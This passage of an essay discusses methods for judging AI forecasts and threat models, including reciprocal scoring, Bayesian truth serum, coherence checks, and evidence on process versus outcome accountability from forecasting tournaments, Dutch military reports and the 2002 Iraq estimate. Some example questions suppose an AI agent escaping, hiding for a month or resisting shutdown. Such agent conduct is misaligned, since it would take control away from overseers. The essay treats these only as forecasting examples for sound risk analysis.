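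The people who best understood others' arguments may have been less worried, which would be a reason to give lower estimates more weight, but the evidence is thin. The top fifth of AI experts was only five people. Superforecasters scored better than experts because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, while the two groups were about equally good at predicting experts. Hadshar notes that superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts with one another.

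People also tend to assume that others think as they do, which lowers the scores of anyone with unusual views. An expert whose own estimate is 30% and who guesses that other experts say 15% will score badly even if 30% is correct. This can't be the whole explanation, because the top scorers' own estimates were below both groups' medians.

Hadshar also cites evidence that people with good reciprocal scores forecast the near future better, but it is unclear whether this holds for distant events. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the tournament's organisers are testing whether these scores are early indicators of long-range reliability, and plan to compare accuracy on questions for 2024, 2030 and 2050.

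Squared distance also barely separates tiny probabilities. Estimates of 0.01% and 1% differ by a factor of a hundred, but the penalty for the gap between them is only about 0.0001. The penalty for the gap between 40% and 45% is 25 times larger. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock therefore recommend logarithmic scores for extreme risks. On a logarithmic score, where zero is perfect, a forecast of 0.01% gets ln(0.0001) = −9.2 if the event happens, and a forecast of 1% gets −4.6.

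### Peer prediction and Bayesian truth serum

Other methods reward people for giving honest opinions and need only one group. Suppose several reviewers read an AI company's risk report and say whether it has a serious flaw. The organiser knows from past reviews that when one reviewer finds such a flaw, another also finds one 60% of the time, and that when one reviewer finds none, another finds one 20% of the time.

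In *peer prediction*, the organiser turns each reviewer's answer into one of those forecasts and scores it against another reviewer's answer. A reviewer who found a flaw has an expected Brier score of 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24 for reporting it and 0.40 for hiding it. Lower scores are better, so the reviewer should report the flaw. But if all the reviewers agree to report no flaw, each scores 0.04, which is better than they could expect from honest reporting.

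*Bayesian truth serum*, which the psychologist Drazen Prelec published in 2004, doesn't require the organiser to know the percentages. The reviewers give their answers and also predict how many others will report a flaw. An answer earns points if it is more common than the group predicted. Suppose half the reviewers report a flaw and predict that 60% will do so, while the other half report none and predict 20%. The geometric mean of these predictions is 34.6%. Each reviewer who reported a flaw earns ln(0.50 / 0.346) ≈ 0.37, and those who reported none lose about 0.12. Everyone also gets a score for the accuracy of their prediction.

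This works because people usually expect their own opinion to be more common than others think it is. The method can also help a well-informed minority. Many people think Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, and those who know it isn't expect many others to get it wrong, so the correct answer is more common than the group predicted, even if most people give the wrong one. Karger and colleagues cite a study in which the method made answers to online surveys more honest. But an honest answer can still be wrong, and paying reviewers to be honest won't reveal a flaw that none of them has noticed.

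### Coherence checks

A reader can find some errors without a second group of forecasters by checking whether the probabilities are consistent with each other. If a threat model gives a 20% chance that an AI agent escapes by 2030 and a 15% chance that one escapes by 2032, at least one of the numbers is wrong, because any escape by 2030 is also an escape by 2032. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock give the similar example of someone who thinks war is less likely in the next three years than in each of those years separately.

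Correcting inconsistent probabilities can improve a forecast's score whatever happens. Suppose someone gives a 60% chance that an event happens and a 60% chance that it doesn't. The squared errors of the two probabilities add up to 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52, whether or not the event happens. Changing both probabilities to 50% lowers the total to 0.50 in either case.

Coherence checks can also show what a forecaster's estimates imply about a related question. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters who later answered a follow-up survey had given AI a median 0.225% chance of causing extinction by 2100. When the survey asked them to assume that AGI arrived by 2070, their median was 1%. The chance of AGI by 2070 multiplied by 1% can't exceed 0.225%, so a superforecaster who gave both medians can't consistently put that chance above 22.5%. One who thought AGI by 2070 more likely than not would have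 to change at least one of these estimates. The same calculation for the experts, who gave 2% and 6%, gives a limit of 33%.

This doesn't prove that anyone made a mistake. The two figures date from different times, and medians can come from different people, whose answers needn't be consistent with each other. The question about AGI didn't specify that AI had to cause the extinction. Passing a coherence check is also weak evidence of accuracy, because someone who gives AGI a 1% chance of arriving by 2070 and a 99% chance of not arriving by then is coherent whether or not 1% is a good estimate.

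### When both groups are wrong

The main weakness of reciprocal scoring is that two groups with the same bias will predict each other well and both be wrong. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI only a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, which it did that year. The organisers did not use reciprocal scoring on questions that resolved this soon, but if they had scored everyone against that 2.3%, forecasters who gave AI a higher chance would have scored worse.

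| Forecast | Distance from superforecasters, squared | Brier score on what happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.00001 | 0.96 |
| 50% | 0.23 | 0.25 |

Reciprocal scoring would have given an almost perfect score to the much worse forecast. Comparing participants with the experts, who gave 8.6%, would have produced the same ranking.

Forecasters have continued to underestimate AI progress. Alexander reports that in the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem that year. In September, OpenAI published an AI solution to one. AI systems now match the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, so it would be cheap to use them as a second team, but they seem to share this bias.

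One reply is to include people with different views. Todd found that the leaders of AI companies were only slightly too optimistic, so a panel that included them would have had a better range of forecasts. But including them conflicts with the rule that neither team should expect the other to be biased. A superforecaster predicting what a team of chief executives will forecast might assume they will exaggerate instead of doing the research. Organisers can avoid this by splitting each kind of forecaster at random between the two teams. They should then publish the median for each kind as well as the overall median, because the overall median alone would hide a minority that was right.

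Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock also suggest comparing the teams' answers with outside benchmarks, such as prediction markets, prominent experts and statistical models. For AI, the most useful benchmark is probably a simple extension of recent trends. Todd says his early forecasts were often halfway between a slow older trend and a faster one that began in 2024, and AI progress stayed on the faster one. A team that had to explain why it expected less than the recent trend might have noticed that its forecast was too low. But someone still has to decide which trend to extend, and in early 2025 there was a reasonable case for either.

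The most promising reply is to pair each question that can't be resolved with related ones that can. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose using clusters of near-term warning signs as the related questions. They would also ask teams to predict each other's answers to every question that events will eventually settle, which they call *shadowing*, so that organisers could check reciprocal scores against what happened. Suppose two teams agree closely about AI in 2045, and both give a 20% chance to each of ten AI events in 2027. If seven of the ten happen, the teams' average Brier score is 0.46, much worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%, so their agreement about 2045 deserves much less weight.

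Organisers shouldn't simply adjust the 2045 forecast by the size of the 2027 error, because forecasters learn. Todd says he had corrected his main mistakes by the end of 2025, and the forecasts for 2025 that Epoch AI scored were close to the actual results on most benchmarks.

### What these methods can judge in an AI document

| Part of the document | Example | Suitable method | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
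| Chance of a distant event | Superintelligence by 2045 | Reciprocal scoring, paired with near-term questions | Shared bias |
| Effect of an action | How long a US–China deal would delay superintelligence | Reciprocal scoring, with and without the deal | Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise |
| Choice of signposts | A test in which an agent resists shutdown | Evidence ratio | The panel may misjudge what the signpost means |
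| Reasons for a forecast | Why an agent could hide for a month | Change in readers' accuracy | Covers only reasons that affect resolvable forecasts |
| Consistency of the numbers | Dates, and probabilities for each step | Coherence checks | Consistent numbers can be wrong |

Organisers have to turn a scenario's prose into precise questions before two teams can forecast it. *AI 2040* would need questions about each step, such as how likely inspectors are to find hidden chips within two years. Organisers should write the questions before recruiting the teams, and include some that will resolve soon.

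None of these methods can settle disagreements about values. *AI 2040* recommends making all AI research public, and whether that would be worth the loss of commercial secrets depends partly on how much a reader values openness and secrecy. Two teams could predict each other's answers perfectly, but their scores would only show how well they knew each other's preferences. Organisers should ask the teams to forecast the effects of publication, and leave the decision to the people responsible for it.

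## Does good process lead to accurate judgment?

When events can't settle whether a forecast is right and other forecasters may share its author's errors, readers judge it by how carefully its author worked. That helps only if careful work leads to accurate judgment. Organisations that employ analysts face the same question when they decide whether to judge them on their methods or their results.

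### Answering for the method or the result

Under *process accountability*, people have to justify how they reached a judgment but are not penalised if it turns out to be wrong. Under *outcome accountability*, they answer for whether the judgment was right, however they reached it. Tetlock and Mellers set out the case for each, and see the American analytic standards as mainly a form of process accountability.

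The case for judging analysts by their process is strongest where luck plays a large part in outcomes, because a short record hardly distinguishes a good analyst from a slightly worse one. An agency that promoted people on such records would often promote the wrong person and would blame good analysts for events nobody could have foreseen.

People who expect unfair blame also protect themselves. Mutual fund managers copy one another because a firm can't fire them all, and forecasters who can't back away from a prediction insist they were right but early. Some people manipulate the measure used to judge them. When the food company Heinz paid division managers a bonus only if earnings rose from the year before, the managers shifted shipment dates and paid early for services to produce steady growth, at a cost to the company. Analysts could similarly choose easy questions or persuade their managers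 to count near misses as successes.

Advocates of outcome accountability fear that process rules turn into ritual. Analysts learn to look rigorous, colleagues approve one another's work, and their agency ends up with a "Potemkin-village" facade that keeps outside critics quiet. Analysts also spend time impressing their superiors that they could have spent understanding the world. Outcome scores leave people free to find methods that aren't in the rulebook. The scores can also protect dissenters, because an analyst whom colleagues dismissed as careless can point to a good record.

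Tetlock and Mellers observe that people's preferences in this debate often depend on whom they distrust. Critics of big companies want numerical targets for the treatment of minorities because they doubt that the companies follow their own fair-hiring procedures, and critics of state schools want test results because they doubt the teaching. Critics of AI companies may likewise distrust a company's account of its safety procedures, but they can't ask to judge the company by outcomes instead, because the outcome they worry about is a catastrophe.

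*Process Versus Outcome Accountability* (Patil, Vieider and Tetlock, 2014) reviews laboratory experiments, most of which favour holding people accountable for their process rather than their outcomes. People who had to explain their methods examined the evidence more thoroughly, gave better-calibrated probabilities and were less likely to persist with a failing plan. But participants in most of these experiments didn't know which methods their evaluators preferred, so they had to prepare for any objection. Employees usually do know, and can follow an approved procedure even if it is a bad one. Experimenters also tended to interview the process groups about their reasoning, which may have made them feel respected, while some outcome groups only got a bonus. These experiments are therefore weak evidence about what happens when authors write to satisfy a published checklist.

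### Ten months of forecasting

Welton Chang and colleagues (2017), including Tetlock and Mellers, tested both kinds of accountability in a forecasting tournament. The experiment had 1,850 forecasters and 137 questions about world events between August 2014 and June 2015, such as whether North Korea would test a long-range missile. The forecasters first took 90 minutes of training in good practice, such as checking how often similar events had happened, revising forecasts as news arrived and reviewing past mistakes. The researchers then randomly assigned them to three groups.

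| Group | What counted | Feedback during the tournament |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | Accuracy | Brier scores when their questions resolved, about three times a month |
| Process | Quality of method | A monthly process score and examples of good explanations |
| Hybrid | Both, equally | Both |

The process score ran from 0 to 100. Half of it measured habits that had correlated with accuracy in the tournament's first three years, such as revising forecasts often and reading the linked news stories. The other half came from ratings by trained forecasters outside the experiment, who judged how useful each written explanation was and how well it applied the training.

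The next table shows the accuracy of each group's average forecast, on the Brier scale from 0 to 2, and how often readers changed their own forecasts after reading one of the group's explanations.

| Group | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Readings that changed the reader's forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.28 | 8.2% |
| Hybrid | 0.30 | 9.9% |
| Process | 0.33 | 10.6% |

All three groups scored much better than 0.50, the score for always answering 50%. The gap between the outcome and process groups was modest but statistically significant, at about a quarter of a standard deviation.

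Among individuals the gap was smaller, at 0.018, and the hybrid group did about as well as the outcome group. The gap may have been smaller because people in the process group gave more similar forecasts. Averaging cancels fewer errors when people make the same ones, so this would have hurt the group's average more than its members' individual accuracy. This explanation would fit the worry that process rules encourage conformity, but it is only a guess, because the two analyses also weighted the forecasts differently.

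As expected, people judged on accuracy were more accurate. In all three groups, those who reported using the recommended practices more often made better forecasts. Yet the process group, which had the strongest incentive to use these practices, did worst. Careful people may both follow good practice and forecast well. If so, rewarding everyone else for following good practice will make them follow it more often without making them much more accurate.

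Chang and colleagues acknowledge that different guidelines or more detailed feedback might have helped the process group more. Still, their rules had better evidence behind them than most organisations' rules do. No checklist for AI scenarios has items that were chosen because they correlated with accuracy over three years.

The process group's explanations helped readers more in total. In 1,000 readings, they would have led readers to change their forecasts about 106 times, compared with 82 for the outcome group. About 85% of changes moved the reader in the right direction. The average improvement per change was the same for all three groups, so readers had no reason to expect a bigger gain per change from the group they found more convincing. The total gain matters for AI documents because authors usually write them to inform other people. Some of the changes may have been responses to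 news and not to the explanation, so the 85% probably overstates how much the explanations helped.

### No accountability and distant questions

Chang and colleagues also report a comparison with forecasters who weren't accountable for anything. These forecasters' average forecast scored 0.41, much worse than the 0.28 for people judged on outcomes. The gap may not be due to accountability alone, because the researchers recruited the unaccountable forecasters through media coverage, with fewer entry requirements, put them on a separate platform, and gave them no training or feedback. The researchers acknowledge that the two groups were not well matched.

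The researchers checked whether training could explain the gap. It probably doesn't, because among people judged on outcomes, average forecasts scored 0.28 with the training and 0.27 without it. But this check can't rule out differences in who joined or in the feedback they got. The researchers' conclusion that outcome accountability helped about twice as much as process accountability relies on this weak comparison, though their ranking of the three randomly assigned groups doesn't. The check also casts some doubt on the guidelines, because the training made no measurable difference to the average forecast in this comparison, although similar training had improved accuracy in earlier years.

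The result may not carry over to questions that are decades away. Individuals in the outcome and process groups were about equally accurate on the tournament's early questions, but the outcome group was more accurate on later ones. This suggests that people learned from their scores, which arrived every week or two. Someone whose only forecast is that superintelligence will arrive by 2045 could wait 19 years for a first score. Without feedback, a promise to judge forecasters on outcomes may make little difference to their accuracy.

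People who write AI scenarios could get some feedback by forecasting dozens of questions that resolve within a year and publishing their scores. They could also ask outsiders to rate their explanations, as in the hybrid group, which kept most of the outcome group's accuracy and most of the process group's persuasiveness. This would teach them about the near future, but the lessons may not hold for 2045.

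### 105 Dutch military reports

Chang and colleagues tested what happens when organisations reward good process. Someone reading a finished threat model wants to know instead whether well-made documents tend to be more accurate. Manger and van der Weide addressed this in a study of Dutch trainee analysts, published in the *Journal of European and American Intelligence Studies* in December 2025.

The reports came from a four-week course in the Netherlands armed forces, where trainees used public sources to write about real security issues. The researchers recovered 248 reports from 2018 to 2024, and 105 of these contained a prediction they could check. The largest group they left out, 92 reports, made no prediction.

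Raters scored the 105 reports on seven of the nine American standards, leaving out those on charts and on consistency with earlier judgments, for a maximum of 21 points. The accuracy standard was narrowed to cover only whether a report described the key factors behind its forecast. The researchers then searched a news database to find out what had happened and calculated a Brier score for each report on the scale from 0 to 1.

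The rank correlation between rigour and Brier score was −0.36. Lower Brier scores are better, so the more rigorous reports in this sample tended to be more accurate. But rigour accounted for only about 13% (0.36 squared) of the variation in the reports' accuracy rankings.

Manger and van der Weide also sorted the reports by whether they were on the right side of 50%. Of the 80 that took a side, 62 were right and 18 were wrong. The correct reports had clearly higher rigour scores. A randomly chosen correct report would outscore a randomly chosen wrong one about three times in four. But about a quarter of the correct reports had poor rigour, and some rigorous reports were wrong. A low score is a reason to be cautious about a report's conclusion, but it doesn't show that the conclusion is wrong.

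The other 25 or so reports gave their event an even chance. Only 28% of those events happened, so the trainees often seem to have used "50–50" to avoid making a judgment. These reports were less rigorous than the successful reports and about as rigorous as the failed ones.

Four of the seven standards showed no significant link with the Brier score.

| Standard | Link with accuracy | Possible reason |
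|---|---|---|
| Describing sources | None found | Describing a source well doesn't make it a good source |
| Separating facts from assumptions | None found | Weak sourcing may have blurred the distinction |
| Considering alternatives | None found | Listing alternatives may not help to judge how likely each one is |
| Relevance to the customer | None found | The trainees' customers were fictional |
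| Explaining uncertainty | Some | |
| Clear, logical argument | Some | |
| Describing the key factors | Some | |

Three easy edits could raise the invented threat model's score from 5 to 11. Two of them concern standards that had no link with accuracy in the Dutch reports, and the third concerns a standard that the study didn't test.

Those standards may still be useful. With 105 reports, a correlation weaker than about 0.19 would not be statistically significant, so the study could have missed small effects. The marks for sourcing also varied little, with none above "good" and an average between "poor" and "fair", which makes any link harder to detect.

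### Why the Dutch result is not causal

The raters scored rigour before the researchers looked up the outcomes, which is the right order. But Manger and van der Weide don't say that the raters were unaware of the outcomes. The predictions' deadlines had already passed, and the reports covered public events that people in military intelligence might well remember.

People often judge a decision by how it turned out, as Tetlock and Mellers point out in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*. A rater who knew that a prediction had come true might have found the argument for it more logical. The standards that were linked to accuracy require at least as much judgment from raters as the ones that weren't, so this bias could explain part of the result. Researchers could avoid it by rating each report before the deadline for its predictions.

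Even with unbiased raters, the study couldn't show that rigour caused accuracy. Talented trainees may both write better reports and forecast better. The year of the course could also matter. In 2021 the average rigour score was 6.65, compared with 8.2 overall, and 45% of predictions failed, compared with about 23% overall. The researchers attribute the failures to an unusually unpredictable year, but the course's teaching team had also changed. If weaker reports coincided with events that were harder to predict, rigour and accuracy would be correlated even if neither affected the other. Comparing only reports from the same year would remove this effect.

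The study may also understate the link between rigour and skill, because each report contained one forecast and luck therefore had a large effect on its Brier score. Manger and van der Weide also found that difficult forecasts were less accurate but no less rigorous, so differences in difficulty probably don't explain the correlation.

The trainees' reports scored 39% of the maximum on average, and the best got 15 out of 21, so the study included no reports near the top of the scale. It is therefore moderate evidence that a careful report is more likely to be right than a careless one, but almost no evidence that an excellent AI threat model is more likely to be right than a good one.

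### The estimate on Iraqi weapons

The best-known failure of intelligence analysis in recent decades, the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate on Iraq's weapons, shows what better process might change. Such estimates are the American intelligence agencies' highest-level kind of document. According to Frontline's *The October '02 National Intelligence Estimate*, the agencies produced this one in a few weeks because Congress was about to vote on war. It expressed high confidence that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and moderate confidence that Iraq did not have nuclear ones, according to a defence of the estimate reproduced by ProCon.

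Iraq had no such stockpiles. A presidential commission concluded that the agencies were wrong in almost all their pre-war judgments about Iraq's weapons. It blamed poor collection, badly checked sources and analysts who relied on assumptions. The defender ProCon quoted said the agencies had been "on solid ground" in how they reached their judgments, even though the judgments were wrong.

In *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010), the political scientist Robert Jervis takes a position between these two. He agrees that the analysts made serious errors. They were too certain, overestimated how many independent sources they had, and gave too little weight to negative reports. Nobody assigned a red team or offered a general alternative explanation for Saddam Hussein's behaviour. But Jervis argues that correcting these errors would have made the estimate less certain without reversing its conclusion.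 In his comparison, the evidence was good enough to win a civil case against Saddam but not a criminal one.

As an invented example, suppose analysts start at even odds that Iraq has the weapons and receive five reports, each twice as likely if the weapons exist as if they don't. If the reports are independent, the odds become 2⁵ = 32 to 1, or about 97%. If the five reports come from only two sources, the odds are 4 to 1, or 80%. Checking the sources properly would make the analysts much less certain, but they would still conclude that Iraq probably had the weapons.

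Since Iraq had no weapons, lowering the estimate from 97% to 80% would improve the Brier score from 0.94 to 0.64, which is still much worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The Dutch study's measure of success and failure would not show this improvement, because both estimates are on the wrong side of 50%.

Lower confidence might also have mattered more later. Suppose weapons inspections then found nothing, and that this was four times as likely if the weapons didn't exist. Analysts who started at 97% would still be at 89%, but those who started at 80% would be at 50%. Jervis would probably reply that an empty site was weaker evidence than that, because Iraq was known for hiding things. He would be right, but the calculation still shows why starting out overconfident makes an error harder to correct later.

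Jervis also objects that the official inquiries took the wrong answer as proof of bad methods. He doubts that anyone would have written the same criticisms if the weapons had turned up, although the analysts' methods would have been the same. He admits that studying failures alone can't show what causes them, because researchers also need to see how analysts worked when they were right. One such case is the agencies' assessments of what Iraq would be like after Saddam, which The National Interest's *Sometimes the CIA is Right* describes as "dead-on". Comparing how the agencies produced the two sets of judgments would be a better test of process than another inquiry into the weapons estimate.

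His argument is a judgment about what analysts would have concluded, so nobody can verify it. But it fits titotal's audit of the *AI 2027* timelines model, which found the model too certain without showing whether its date was too early or too late. A careful review often doesn't replace a wrong conclusion with the right one. But if it lowers a threat model's estimated probability of harm from 95% to 70%, the threat model has usually improved, even if the harm never happens.

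### Blame for the last mistake

Wrong conclusions also affect what organisations do next. Critics blamed US intelligence agencies for not connecting the evidence before the attacks of 11 September 2001, and later for connecting too much in their assessments of Iraq's weapons. Tetlock and Mellers call this "accountability ping-pong" and warn that it changes which errors analysts make without reducing the total.

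Suppose an analyst gives a warning in 69% of cases with a real threat and 31% of harmless cases. After being criticized for missing a threat, the analyst starts warning on weaker evidence, and the rates rise to 84% and 50%. Under standard assumptions, the analyst is no better than before at telling threats from harmless cases.

AI forecasters face the same pressure. If people mock a group for predicting an early date, it can publish a later one without having learned anything, and if progress then speeds up, critics can push it toward an earlier date again. Outcome accountability works better when it covers many forecasts, including the dull ones, and gives forecasters credit for threats they correctly dismissed.

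### Writing to the criteria

Process criteria also become less informative once authors know them, because careless authors can learn to score high without taking more care. Suppose half of AI threat models are careful and half are careless, and reviewers using a new checklist give high scores to 80% of the careful ones and 20% of the careless ones. A high-scoring threat model then has an 80% chance of being careful. If half of the careless authors who would have scored low read the checklist and learn to score high, 60% of careless threat models get high scores, and that chance falls to 80 / (80 + 60), or about 57%.

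The Dutch correlation probably doesn't reflect this effect, because the researchers applied the American scale to archived reports. The trainees had learned good practice, but they had little reason to write for that scale. If a government announced that it would judge threat models by the same standards, the correlation of −0.36 would probably weaken.

Keeping the criteria secret may not solve the problem. Chang and colleagues told the process group roughly how they calculated the scores, but not which habits they counted. They also asked raters to judge whether explanations were useful, so that nobody could score well just by repeating the training. The process group still fell behind. Secrecy also prevents authors from learning from the standards.

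Writing to meet the criteria can improve the work. An author who adds a section on alternatives only to please reviewers may discover while writing it that one alternative is more likely than the main story. Turner and Kokotajlo found the gap in their plan for a pause in much the same way. This benefit depends largely on whether an author can meet a criterion without doing the work behind it.

| Criterion | Easy way to meet it | Version that is harder to fake |
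|---|---|---|
| Sources | Name two experts | State what each source measured and what result would have weakened the claim |
| Assumptions | Label some sentences "assumption" | Show how the conclusion changes if each one is false |
| Alternatives | Mention one and dismiss it | Give each alternative a probability |
| Uncertainty | Add "probably" | Give a probability for a dated event that someone else will score |

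The harder versions require more from authors, who can still guess the probabilities carelessly. But the guesses are on record, so an author who makes them up to satisfy reviewers risks a bad score later.

Tetlock and Mellers suggest checking process ratings against results. American agencies already have years of managers' ratings of how analysts work, and could compare them with the accuracy of those analysts' later judgments. The comparison would also help reveal whether managers give better ratings to analysts who agree with them, as Tetlock and Mellers warn they may.

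A funder of AI research could run a stronger test by giving the checklist in advance to a random half of the authors it supports, then asking all of them for probabilities on the same near-term questions. If the authors with the checklist got higher ratings but no better Brier scores, the funder would know that its checklist was teaching people to look careful. If their Brier scores were also better, the funder would have the first direct evidence that publishing such criteria makes AI forecasts more accurate.
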